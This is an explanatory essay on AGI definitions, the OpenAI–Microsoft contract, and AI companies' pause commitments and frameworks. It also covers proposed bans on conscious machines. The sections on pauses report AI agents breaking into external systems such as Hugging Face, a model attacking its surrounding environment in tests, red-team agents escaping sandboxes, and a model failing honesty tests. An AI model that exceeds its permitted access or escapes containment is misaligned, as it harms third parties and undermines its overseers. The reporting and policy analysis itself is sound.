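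Executives at both companies had dismissed the concept of AGI. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, two months before he signed an agreement that depended on it. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have since described a different goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, which they plan to define when the time comes.

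### The clause in 2026

The panel's role lasted six months. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement on 27 February that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement without mentioning AGI.

Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider, and Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the technology news site The Verge both read this wording as the end of the AGI clause.

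They are almost certainly right about the main terms, since exclusivity has ended and the payments now depend on a date and a cap. But OpenAI's April announcement does not cover two smaller terms: Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods, which AGI could have ended early, and the limit on computing power for Microsoft's own AGI work. The full contract is still private, so outsiders cannot tell whether AGI still affects either one.

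The companies stopped arguing about what counts as artificial general intelligence by making almost nothing in the contract depend on it. Like the Erewhonians, they used dates instead. They could do this because both mainly wanted a predictable share of the money, whereas legislators who want to forbid a kind of machine cannot replace its definition with a payment schedule.

### Scoring a machine like a person

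In the same month as the panel agreement, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposed a much more detailed test. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI.

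"A Definition of AGI" bases its test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which skills tend to go together in human test results. Most major intelligence tests now rest on this theory. The paper takes ten broad abilities from it and gives each one 10 per cent of the total score. Testers give the AI questions like those in tests for people, such as continuing a pattern or recalling a story, and add up the points. An AI counts as AGI only if it scores 100 per cent.

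| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

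GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. One of the memory questions is "You met this person yesterday, what was her name?" The paper describes both models as "jagged", which fits these results well. An overall verdict of "AGI" or "not AGI" would hide these differences.

A total can hide them too. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence means being consistently adequate across all the abilities, so that strength in one should not fully make up for a serious weakness in another. It compares results under different values of an exponent, *p*. If *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ are the ten abilities on a scale from 0 to 1, the generalised average is

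((*x*₁^*p* + … + *x*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

When *p* is 1, the score is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57 per cent. When *p* is ½, low scores count for more, and GPT-5 falls to 49 per cent and GPT-4 to 15 per cent. As *p* approaches zero, one complete failure brings the score to zero, so both models score zero.

If a contract set the threshold below 100 per cent, the choice of formula could decide whether a machine passed. With a threshold of 90 per cent, for example, a machine with perfect scores on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would just pass under the ordinary average but get zero under the strictest formula. The choice would not matter in a contract that required full marks, because a machine with ten perfect scores gets 100 per cent under every formula.

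If a machine needed full marks to be judged as intelligent as a well-educated adult, a blind professor would fail the same test, because she would lose all the points for visual processing and some for working memory. The paper also deliberately leaves out specialised professional skills and describes its subject as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", so the score was never meant to settle whether a machine meets the definition in OpenAI's charter.

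### The dispute over Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, four months after the amendment. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He told Fortune (2026) that AGI had arrived piece by piece and that calling Astra the first AGI was "reasonable".

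According to Fortune, OpenAI used to define artificial general intelligence as a system that can do *all* economically valuable work at least as well as humans. Its charter requires only *most* such work, which is a far lower standard.

Reporters disagreed about what Brockman had claimed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, treated his remarks as a plain claim that AGI had arrived, while the technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, summed them up as "yes-ish". OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Brockman could be vague because the main payments were no longer at stake. If the October 2025 terms had still applied, lawyers would have had to decide whether a president's personal opinion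 at a press briefing counted as a declaration by the company.

Much of the argument was about one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize. It puts an AI into simple game-like environments without instructions, and the AI has to work out the rules and the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. The standard for comparison is the second-best of ten people who are new to the game, and the score for each level is

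(human actions / AI actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. If the person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 20, the AI gets 25 per cent for that level. In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1 per cent overall.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model. Astra got 62.7 per cent with the standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model selects, and 99.9 per cent with software that also preserves its internal reasoning from one request to the next. Someone might prefer the higher figure if they count the memory around the model as part of Astra, and the lower if they count only the trained model. A contract would have to specify whether the "system" included that memory.

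Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, called Astra the best model the organisation had ever tested, but the organisation declined to call it AGI. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, ARC Prize's reason was that closed, predictable puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed but expects many problems with open-ended tasks.

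ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and no set of games could establish that. A machine that learns simple games much more slowly than people do fails the definition, but one that learns them quickly may still be slow to learn plumbing or diplomacy. ARC Prize can therefore deny that a machine that succeeds at its games is AGI without moving the goalposts.

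### How each definition would have ruled

| Definition | Who decides | Evidence needed | Astra in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | OpenAI's board, until October 2025 | Comparison with people across most paid work | Unproven, and probably not AGI if physical work counts |
| $100 billion profit | OpenAI's board, until October 2025 | Accounts or a forecast | Not on past profits; disputed on a forecast |
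| Expert panel | OpenAI declares, the panel verifies | Unpublished | No ruling without a formal declaration |
| AGI score | Anyone who runs the tests | Full marks in all ten abilities | Not AGI if it cannot store long-term memories |
| ARC Prize | ARC Prize, for its own purposes | Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do | Not established |

The charter is the hardest of these to apply. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a test of operating a computer, 59.3 per cent on realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on automating longer workflows. These scores do not show that Astra does most paid work better than the people who do it now. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark compares AI with professionals, but according to EconoTimes (2026), OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra.

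OpenAI was still making large losses in 2025, so it could not have claimed to have already made anything close to $100 billion in profit. It could only have argued that Astra was able to make that much. The AGI score would depend heavily on memory. The software that raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result preserves its reasoning within one environment, which is much less than remembering a person it met the day before.

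In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) found a similar split before Astra existed. The preprint tests the claim that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of five kinds of definition, only those based on task performance supported the claim, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so the exact results need checking. But the preprint makes a persuasive case that better machines will not end the argument, because the definitions measure different things.

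The other three test machines (the calculator, the chess engine and the conscious but weak machine) are too narrow to qualify as AGI under the charter, the AGI score or ARC Prize's definition. A narrow machine could have qualified only under the profit test, if OpenAI had found one that made enough profit.

People who agree that AGI has arrived disagree about when. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, calls Astra AGI, but he had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Under the October 2025 terms, the payments would have needed an end date, and at 20 per cent of $30 billion a year, the six months between March and September would have been worth $3 billion.

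## AI companies' own promises to stop

The AGI clause was part of a contract, so OpenAI or Microsoft could have sued the other over it. AI companies have also told the public that they will stop work on a machine if it becomes too dangerous. These promises are self-imposed restrictions, which the companies can withdraw. The company usually defines what counts as too dangerous, runs the tests and decides what the results mean.

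### "More powerful than GPT-4"

The best-known early call to stop came from outside the companies, in the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023). It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its best model, eight days earlier. The letter has 31,810 signatures.

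The letter does not define "powerful". A laboratory could have measured power by the computation used in training, by the number of parameters or by test scores, and these measures can rank models differently. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, did better than the original GPT-4 on standard tests, although its developer used less than half as much computation to train it. OpenAI had also kept GPT-4's size and training computation secret, so other laboratories could not tell whether they were about to exceed them. GPT-4's test scores were public, but a laboratory cannot test its own model until it has trained it.

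It is also unclear whether the letter covered improvements to GPT-4. OpenAI could have trained the model further or given it better software tools, and each improvement would have produced something slightly more powerful than the GPT-4 of March 2023. The letter could be read as banning all of this work or only the next big model.

In the letter, the Future of Life Institute quoted an OpenAI statement that the most advanced developers might one day have to "agree to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". The institute replied, "That point is now", but did not use a limit on computing power to define the pause. Such a limit would have been more measurable, and inspectors could at least have tried to check it. The institute also asked for the pause to be "public and verifiable", which is difficult when nobody knows exactly what has to stop.

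No leading laboratory announced a pause, and developers kept training larger models. The vague wording probably made little difference, because the laboratories did not accept the request in any form. But on 19 September 2023, three days before the requested six-month pause would have ended, Anthropic published its own promise.

### How a capability threshold works

Anthropic called its promise the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published a similar document, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. Both use capability thresholds. Each company names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and chooses tests for it. It then sets out the safeguards a model with that ability would need, and promises not to go ahead without them.

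Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter ones for more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to "pause the development and deployment process" if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

OpenAI's framework covers biological, chemical and cybersecurity dangers, and AI that improves itself. It has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists two abilities that would each put a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. One is finding previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and turning them into working attacks, all without human help. The other is planning and carrying out a new kind of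 attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

These tests are much more specific than "more powerful than GPT-4". A team can give a model a well-protected program and see whether it breaks in. But the first test requires success against "many" systems, without giving a number, and the second requires a "novel" strategy, although most attacks borrow from earlier ones. The promise also depends on what counts as an adequate safeguard, so a company could apply the threshold strictly and still go ahead by deciding that fairly weak protections were enough.

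A capability threshold sets conditions on how a company handles a machine, but doesn't permanently forbid the machine. A company may build the most dangerous system its framework describes if the safeguards are good enough. Sanders and Casar's bill, by contrast, would have officials supervise the destruction of a superintelligence however well its owner had secured it.

The Critical cyber threshold does not cover the pocket calculator or the chess engine, because they cannot attack anything. The threshold does not require generality, so it could cover a narrow program that only broke into computers. It covers a leading language-model agent once the agent is good enough at hacking. The conscious but weak machine would never reach the threshold, and its experiences would not count toward it.

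### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from version 3.0 of its policy, released on 24 February 2026. Firstpost reports that Anthropic confirmed it would no longer follow its commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" when its safety measures had not kept pace with them. The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Semafor reported the same month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

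Anthropic had previously promised to stop in certain circumstances, and it now mostly promises to explain what it is doing. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In line with that aim, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports, with rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access. The policy also recommends safety measures for the whole industry, and an appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

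An Anthropic employee defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The employee writes that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones. The employee concedes that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to sail past the Sirens.

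Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them now think that no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. He says they also ask why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic cannot keep.

The defence is a fair reading of the document, since an organisation that reserves the right to change its mind has not lied when it does. But a promise with this exception was always weak protection against a race between companies. If every company may drop its promise when its rivals have not made one, each can wait for the others, and none is bound. The exception also applies when the promise matters most, because a company gives up much more by pausing when it has serious competitors.

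By May 2026, Anthropic had published eight versions of its policy, including three in the three months after version 3.0. Frequent revision makes sense for a document about fast-moving technology, but it makes the promise to stop harder to rely on, because a limit written for one generation of models may have changed by the time the next arrives. Google has also abandoned a pledge about weapons.

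### OpenAI's first Critical model

OpenAI's threshold faced its first serious test on 6 August 2026, when its staff concluded that they could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the company's unreleased Astra model. OpenAI announced this the next day and paused internal work on Astra except where it already met stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading laboratory had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

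OpenAI restricted the model without proof that it met the framework's definition, because it could not rule that out. The definition covers models that can do certain things, so a company in a hurry could have waited for proof of those abilities before imposing restrictions. OpenAI's caution had a relatively small downside, because the company could lift the restrictions if further tests went well. A prosecutor under the American bill could hardly jail an executive merely because nobody had ruled out that a model was superintelligent.

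Further tests confirmed the suspicion, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designated Astra the company's first Critical model. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a public benchmark of known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found new weaknesses in both.

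Two well-protected systems are not obviously "many", so OpenAI seems to have read its own definition cautiously, or to have relied on the second test or on unpublished evidence. The company's freedom to interpret the wording favoured safety here, but another company, or OpenAI at another time, could decide from the same results that the model had not reached the threshold.

Two days after the designation, OpenAI began releasing Astra to customers. The company had decided that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It initially gave the most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later to more people working on defence. Ordinary users got a version with more refusals and monitoring. The release began four weeks after the first warning.

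OpenAI published some of the evidence for its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests in a set of tests that used tricks to get around its rules, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 per cent still had to get past separate software that looks for misuse. OpenAI published no minimum refusal rate, so readers cannot tell whether there was one or, if so, how easily Astra met it.

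It is also unclear how independent the people applying the framework are. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July, weeks before the decision on Astra, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) states that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group may review decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The committee is further from the commercial business than the staff who train the models, but it still belongs to the same organisation.

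### Pauses that followed incidents

During 2026, AI agents that companies were training or testing repeatedly reached external computer systems without permission. The most serious case was the breach of Hugging Face in July. OpenAI responded by immediately stopping some of its research, then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and a program rewards successful attempts.

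OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which gives both the breach and Astra's possible Critical rating as reasons for slowing down. *Path to Astra* later attributes the two-week pause to the breach. OpenAI therefore restricted Astra under its written threshold but paused training more widely because of the breach. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, when it had new security rules in place.

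The breach showed that the framework's Critical threshold was too narrow to predict which models would cause trouble. OpenAI says that Astra, the first model it had designated Critical, was not involved, so the models that broke into Hugging Face were below the highest threshold when they did so. In late September, Sam Altman still considered the breach the company's most severe event.

It may also have been over-inclusive. After the breach, OpenAI built a test to find out whether a model would attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was below the Critical threshold, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests when run without its usual safeguards. Astra, which was above the threshold, never did. OpenAI designed these tests itself, and a model that behaves well in one set may behave badly in another, so the result does not establish that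 Astra is safe. But it does illustrate the difference between what a machine *can* do, which the threshold measures, and what it *tends* to do, which also mattered in the incidents.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its rules. Its August post describes the need for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. The company now wants evidence of good behaviour throughout training as well as tests of ability.

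One of the new rules is a much smaller promise to stop. Monitoring software watches certain training runs and raises an alarm if a model seems to have crossed an important security boundary. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that staff must pause the run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. The rule has a clear trigger and a deadline, and it names who must apply it. Nobody has to decide whether a whole model is too dangerous, but the rule works only if the software notices the problem.

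Anthropic initially saw no need to follow OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that, according to Anthropic, its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Twelve days later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. Anthropic no longer had a written promise that required a pause. It had disclosed incidents of its own in July, so incidents probably prompted this pause too.

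OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). This condition openly leaves the decision to the company, but does not specify which safeguards are needed or how confident the company has to be.

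Outsiders had trouble establishing even the dates of the pause. The Los Angeles Times dated the decision to Friday 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives OpenAI's later account, in which the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, which implies that it began on about 20 September. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October. The pause ended before most people knew how long it was, although the 2023 letter had asked for one that people could verify.

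OpenAI used the time to test its defences. Teams of its own agents tried to escape from their restricted environments and found flaws, which the company repaired. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they said on 22 October that they had not verified this.

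### Models held back since September

At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reports that the model failed tests of safety and alignment, including honesty. Alignment is how reliably a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model so far, but its successor still failed these tests, so a company cannot assume that good behaviour carries over from one model to the next.

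OpenAI decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed tests of its behaviour, not after a new capability rating or a single public incident. In November, the company still listed it among the models it was holding back. By then OpenAI had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

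On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it had built specifically to find and exploit security flaws, despite rating it Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that a small group of vetted customers got access first, with all approved customers of OpenAI's most advanced security programme to follow within weeks. The company's researchers had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has begun to fix them. Someone who wants to keep dangerous tools away from criminals could support this release, but the threshold does not help someone who thinks nobody should build machines with such abilities, because it did not stop OpenAI from building one.

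Anthropic went further on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A pause in general release does not by itself stop a company from training models, offering them to selected customers or using them internally, including to help build the next model.

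The table sets out the 2023 request and the main commitments and decisions that followed.

| Promise or request | Line | Who judged | Reached? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Systems "more powerful than GPT-4" | Nobody named | Yes, on almost any measure | No leading laboratory paused |
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | The next safety level, without adequate safeguards | Anthropic | No announced pause under this rule | Dropped in February 2026 |
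| OpenAI's framework, December 2023 | Critical cyber capability, without adequate safeguards | OpenAI | Capability reached by Astra | Kept, by OpenAI's account: some work paused, cyber access restricted; framework under revision |
| OpenAI's condition for resuming training, September 2026 | Confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI | Yes, according to OpenAI | Kept, by OpenAI's account; training resumed after 11 days |
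| Tests before the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safe and honest behaviour | OpenAI | Model failed | Release called off; model still held back in November |
| Anthropic's pause in general release, November 2026 | Safety measures that keep up with development | Anthropic | Not yet, according to Anthropic | In force when announced |

### Whether competition defeats voluntary limits

Many people expect voluntary limits to fail because a company that stops alone loses customers, staff and money to companies that carry on. The best evidence for this is that Anthropic, a company founded on concern about safety, gave up the central promise in its policy and named competition as a cause. The laboratories' response to the 2023 letter also fits this explanation, though some may have thought that a pause was unnecessary.

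The events since July 2026 are harder to explain if AI companies always put competition first. OpenAI stopped part of its training while Anthropic, a close rival, was saying it had no need to. OpenAI wrote that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to sell within weeks.

These decisions involved some sacrifice, but they may also have been good business. A company whose agents break into other people's systems risks lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra was also easier because OpenAI was already selling the original Astra, and few businesses would want to rely on a model that had failed a test of honesty.

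The pauses in training were short, too. The two that OpenAI announced add up to 25 days, although some work stopped for longer. Scher and colleagues estimated a six-month lead over China, and a company that far ahead can stop for a few weeks and still be ahead. These pauses are therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if stopping meant falling behind. Anthropic's withdrawn promise could have required a much longer stop, because it set no deadline for adequate safeguards.

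Competition therefore seems to limit how long a company will stop more than whether it stops at all. This fits Anthropic's decision in February to remove an open-ended commitment, and the brief pauses that followed. The conclusion is tentative because it rests on two companies and a few months. If Anthropic's latest pause lasts a year, it would contradict this conclusion.

The written promises were a poor guide to what the companies did. Anthropic removed its promise to pause and then paused twice. OpenAI's framework led it to restrict Astra, but its wider pauses in training followed incidents that OpenAI had not anticipated in the framework. A reader of both documents in March 2026 would have expected Anthropic to be less likely than OpenAI to stop, and would have had little idea when either might stop.

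A written threshold still has some advantages over a decision made during a crisis. Outsiders can use it to ask why a company has not stopped, and worried employees can cite it. A company that reacts only to incidents has to wait for one, which is risky if the first serious incident might be irreversible.

### From pausing to pacing

The companies' answer to the problem of competition is to slow down together. By mid-August 2026, according to Axios, all the leading AI companies had signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Axios called "pacing" a more anodyne term and noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. The word is also more flexible than "pause," which implies a beginning and an end, because a company can say it is pacing its work at almost any speed.

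Amodei took up the idea on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed with the call and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

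Evaluators inside a company could address some of the weaknesses in the earlier promises. They might see test results before the company decided how to present them, and they could confirm when a pause began and ended. Even with full access, they would still need a definition of what to look for. Unless they also had the power to stop a training run, the company would still make the final decision.

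Companies would find it harder to coordinate on speed, because they would have to agree on what to slow down, and each would want a measure that suited its own strengths. One with plenty of chips might prefer a limit on releases, while one with efficient methods might prefer a limit on computing power. In the United States, an agreement between competitors to hold back their products could also break antitrust law unless the government allowed it.

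In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced the November pause and proposed principles for legislation. He argues that the size of the risk depends on choices, including whether developers "are willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". By adding "or required", he concedes a good deal to people who doubt voluntary promises, because a company can be required to hold a model back only if someone else has the power to insist.

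In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz explains that Amodei lists five elements an effective law needs at minimum and opposes any broad move by Congress to override stronger state laws. Amodei also defends his "race to the top" strategy, in which Anthropic adopts a good practice and uses competition for staff and customers to push other companies to copy it. He says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission.

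Mowshowitz accepts that this sometimes works. But he objects that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence to keep its influence, which encourages everyone else to race. If the industry's best practices are still far from adequate, as he believes, spreading them does little to make up for going faster. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place. Amodei's strategy depends on responsible practices being enough to make the risk very small, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this in the essay without arguing for it.

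The American government has not offered to set a pace for AI development. In September, President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, but he thinks fears about them are exaggerated. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there.

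## Bans on machines that are conscious or seem to be

AI companies' thresholds concern what a machine can do or how it behaves, so a machine that suffered but could do very little would never reach them. Some philosophers want to stop people building such a machine, however safe it is. Some lawmakers, and at least one senior technology executive, worry instead about machines that only seem to have experiences, because users may become dependent on them or campaign for their rights. Officials could enforce a ban on machines that seem conscious by looking at what a machine does and how people react to it, but to enforce a ban on conscious machines they would have to find out whether a machine actually has experiences.

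### Metzinger's argument for a moratorium

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, called for a global ban until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or indirectly and knowingly risks" creating conscious experience in machines. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any being that can suffer deserves moral consideration, whatever it is made of and however unintelligent it is.
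2. Reducing suffering matters more than increasing happiness.
3. Nobody should risk adding to the world's suffering without very good reasons, least of all if the increase could be huge and irreversible.
4. Machines may one day be conscious. Some of them could suffer, and they could far outnumber people.
5. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that applies to anything other than a living body, so nobody can calculate the risk.
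6. It is unethical to run a risk of this size that nobody can calculate.

Metzinger concludes that the research should stop while scientists and philosophers work out what suffering is. Depending on what they learn, governments could lift the ban before 2050 or extend it.

He does not predict that machines will be conscious, and allows that there may still be no conscious machines many centuries from now. But he thinks evolution has already caused one explosion of suffering, by producing vast numbers of animals that can feel pain, and that people should not start another. He estimates that at most a few million policymakers, engineers and scientists will have any real influence over whether a second one happens.

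The argument depends heavily on the second premise, which Metzinger mostly assumes. Someone who gives happiness equal weight could reply that conscious machines might enjoy their existence, in which case a ban would prevent a great deal of good. The sixth premise is also disputable, because nobody can calculate the harm from delay either. If research on conscious machines would have led to better treatments for pain, the moratorium would prolong existing suffering to prevent suffering that might never occur.

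*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls Metzinger's argument unsound in its present form and accuses him of a category error. It says he argues that conscious machines would cause an explosion of human-like suffering. This overstates his claim, since he argues only that there is a risk, and he repeatedly stresses that machines might suffer in ways no human could imagine. But he admits that we know suffering only from living things, and a critic can reasonably doubt whether the concept applies to software at all.

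### What the moratorium would forbid

The moratorium clearly covers a laboratory that sets out to build a conscious machine, but it is much less clear whether it covers a company that trains a large language model to write computer code. If the company's staff believe that the model cannot be conscious, they are not *knowingly* risking anything. The wording therefore gives companies a reason not to investigate whether their models could be conscious, much as Sanders and Casar's recklessness standard would discourage them from forecasting what their models will be able to do. Yet a company might create suffering without meaning to. Metzinger suggests that a machine that could suffer might learn faster, because it would have a motive to improve that it could not switch off.

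The ban could also stop the research that is supposed to allow it to be lifted. Metzinger warns that the work needed to understand artificial suffering may produce the first machine that suffers. A better understanding could also help someone cause suffering on purpose.

Metzinger begins by proposing four conditions, all of which a system must meet in order to suffer. It must be conscious. It must have a conscious model of itself, so that it experiences the suffering as its own. It must have states that it wants to end. Finally, it must be unable to recognise these states as internal representations, just as someone looking through a clean window sees the garden and not the glass. He calls this last condition transparency.

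A system that fails any one of these conditions cannot suffer, so engineers have several ways to build a conscious machine that doesn't suffer. For example, they could let it see its frustration as merely a signal in a model. Metzinger cites a paper by Agarwal and Edelman that supports this idea but points out that the extra processing would make the machine less efficient. A commercial developer would therefore have a reason to leave that processing out.

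A ban on machines that meet all four conditions would be much narrower than the moratorium. But Metzinger wants the ban to begin earlier, with the deliberate creation of any conscious self-model, "however rudimentary", because he thinks the capacity to suffer could develop from one. An inspector would have trouble applying either rule, because software can contain a detailed model of the robot it controls without anyone knowing whether the robot experiences that model.

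### Machines whose moral status is unclear

In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that a machine with no morally relevant difference from a human being would deserve similar consideration, and that its makers would owe it more than they owe a human stranger, just as parents owe more to their children. They recommend that developers avoid designing machines whose moral status is unclear, though they do not object to conscious machines as such. Schwitzgebel has since called this recommendation the design policy of the excluded middle.

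The policy is a response to a dilemma. In a care home fire, for example, a rescuer could have time to save either one resident or five robots that might be persons. If she saves the robots and they feel nothing, she has let someone die to save equipment, but if she saves the resident and the robots are persons, she has let five people die to save one. The same problem would arise whenever an owner wanted to delete such a machine or a court had to weigh its interests against a human's.

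A half measure, such as a law giving each robot half the weight of a person, would not solve the problem. It would badly wrong the robots if they were persons and needlessly sacrifice human interests if they were not. Schwitzgebel and Garza's policy would avoid the choice by having developers build only machines that clearly lack moral status and machines that clearly have it. People would then have to treat the machines that have moral status accordingly.

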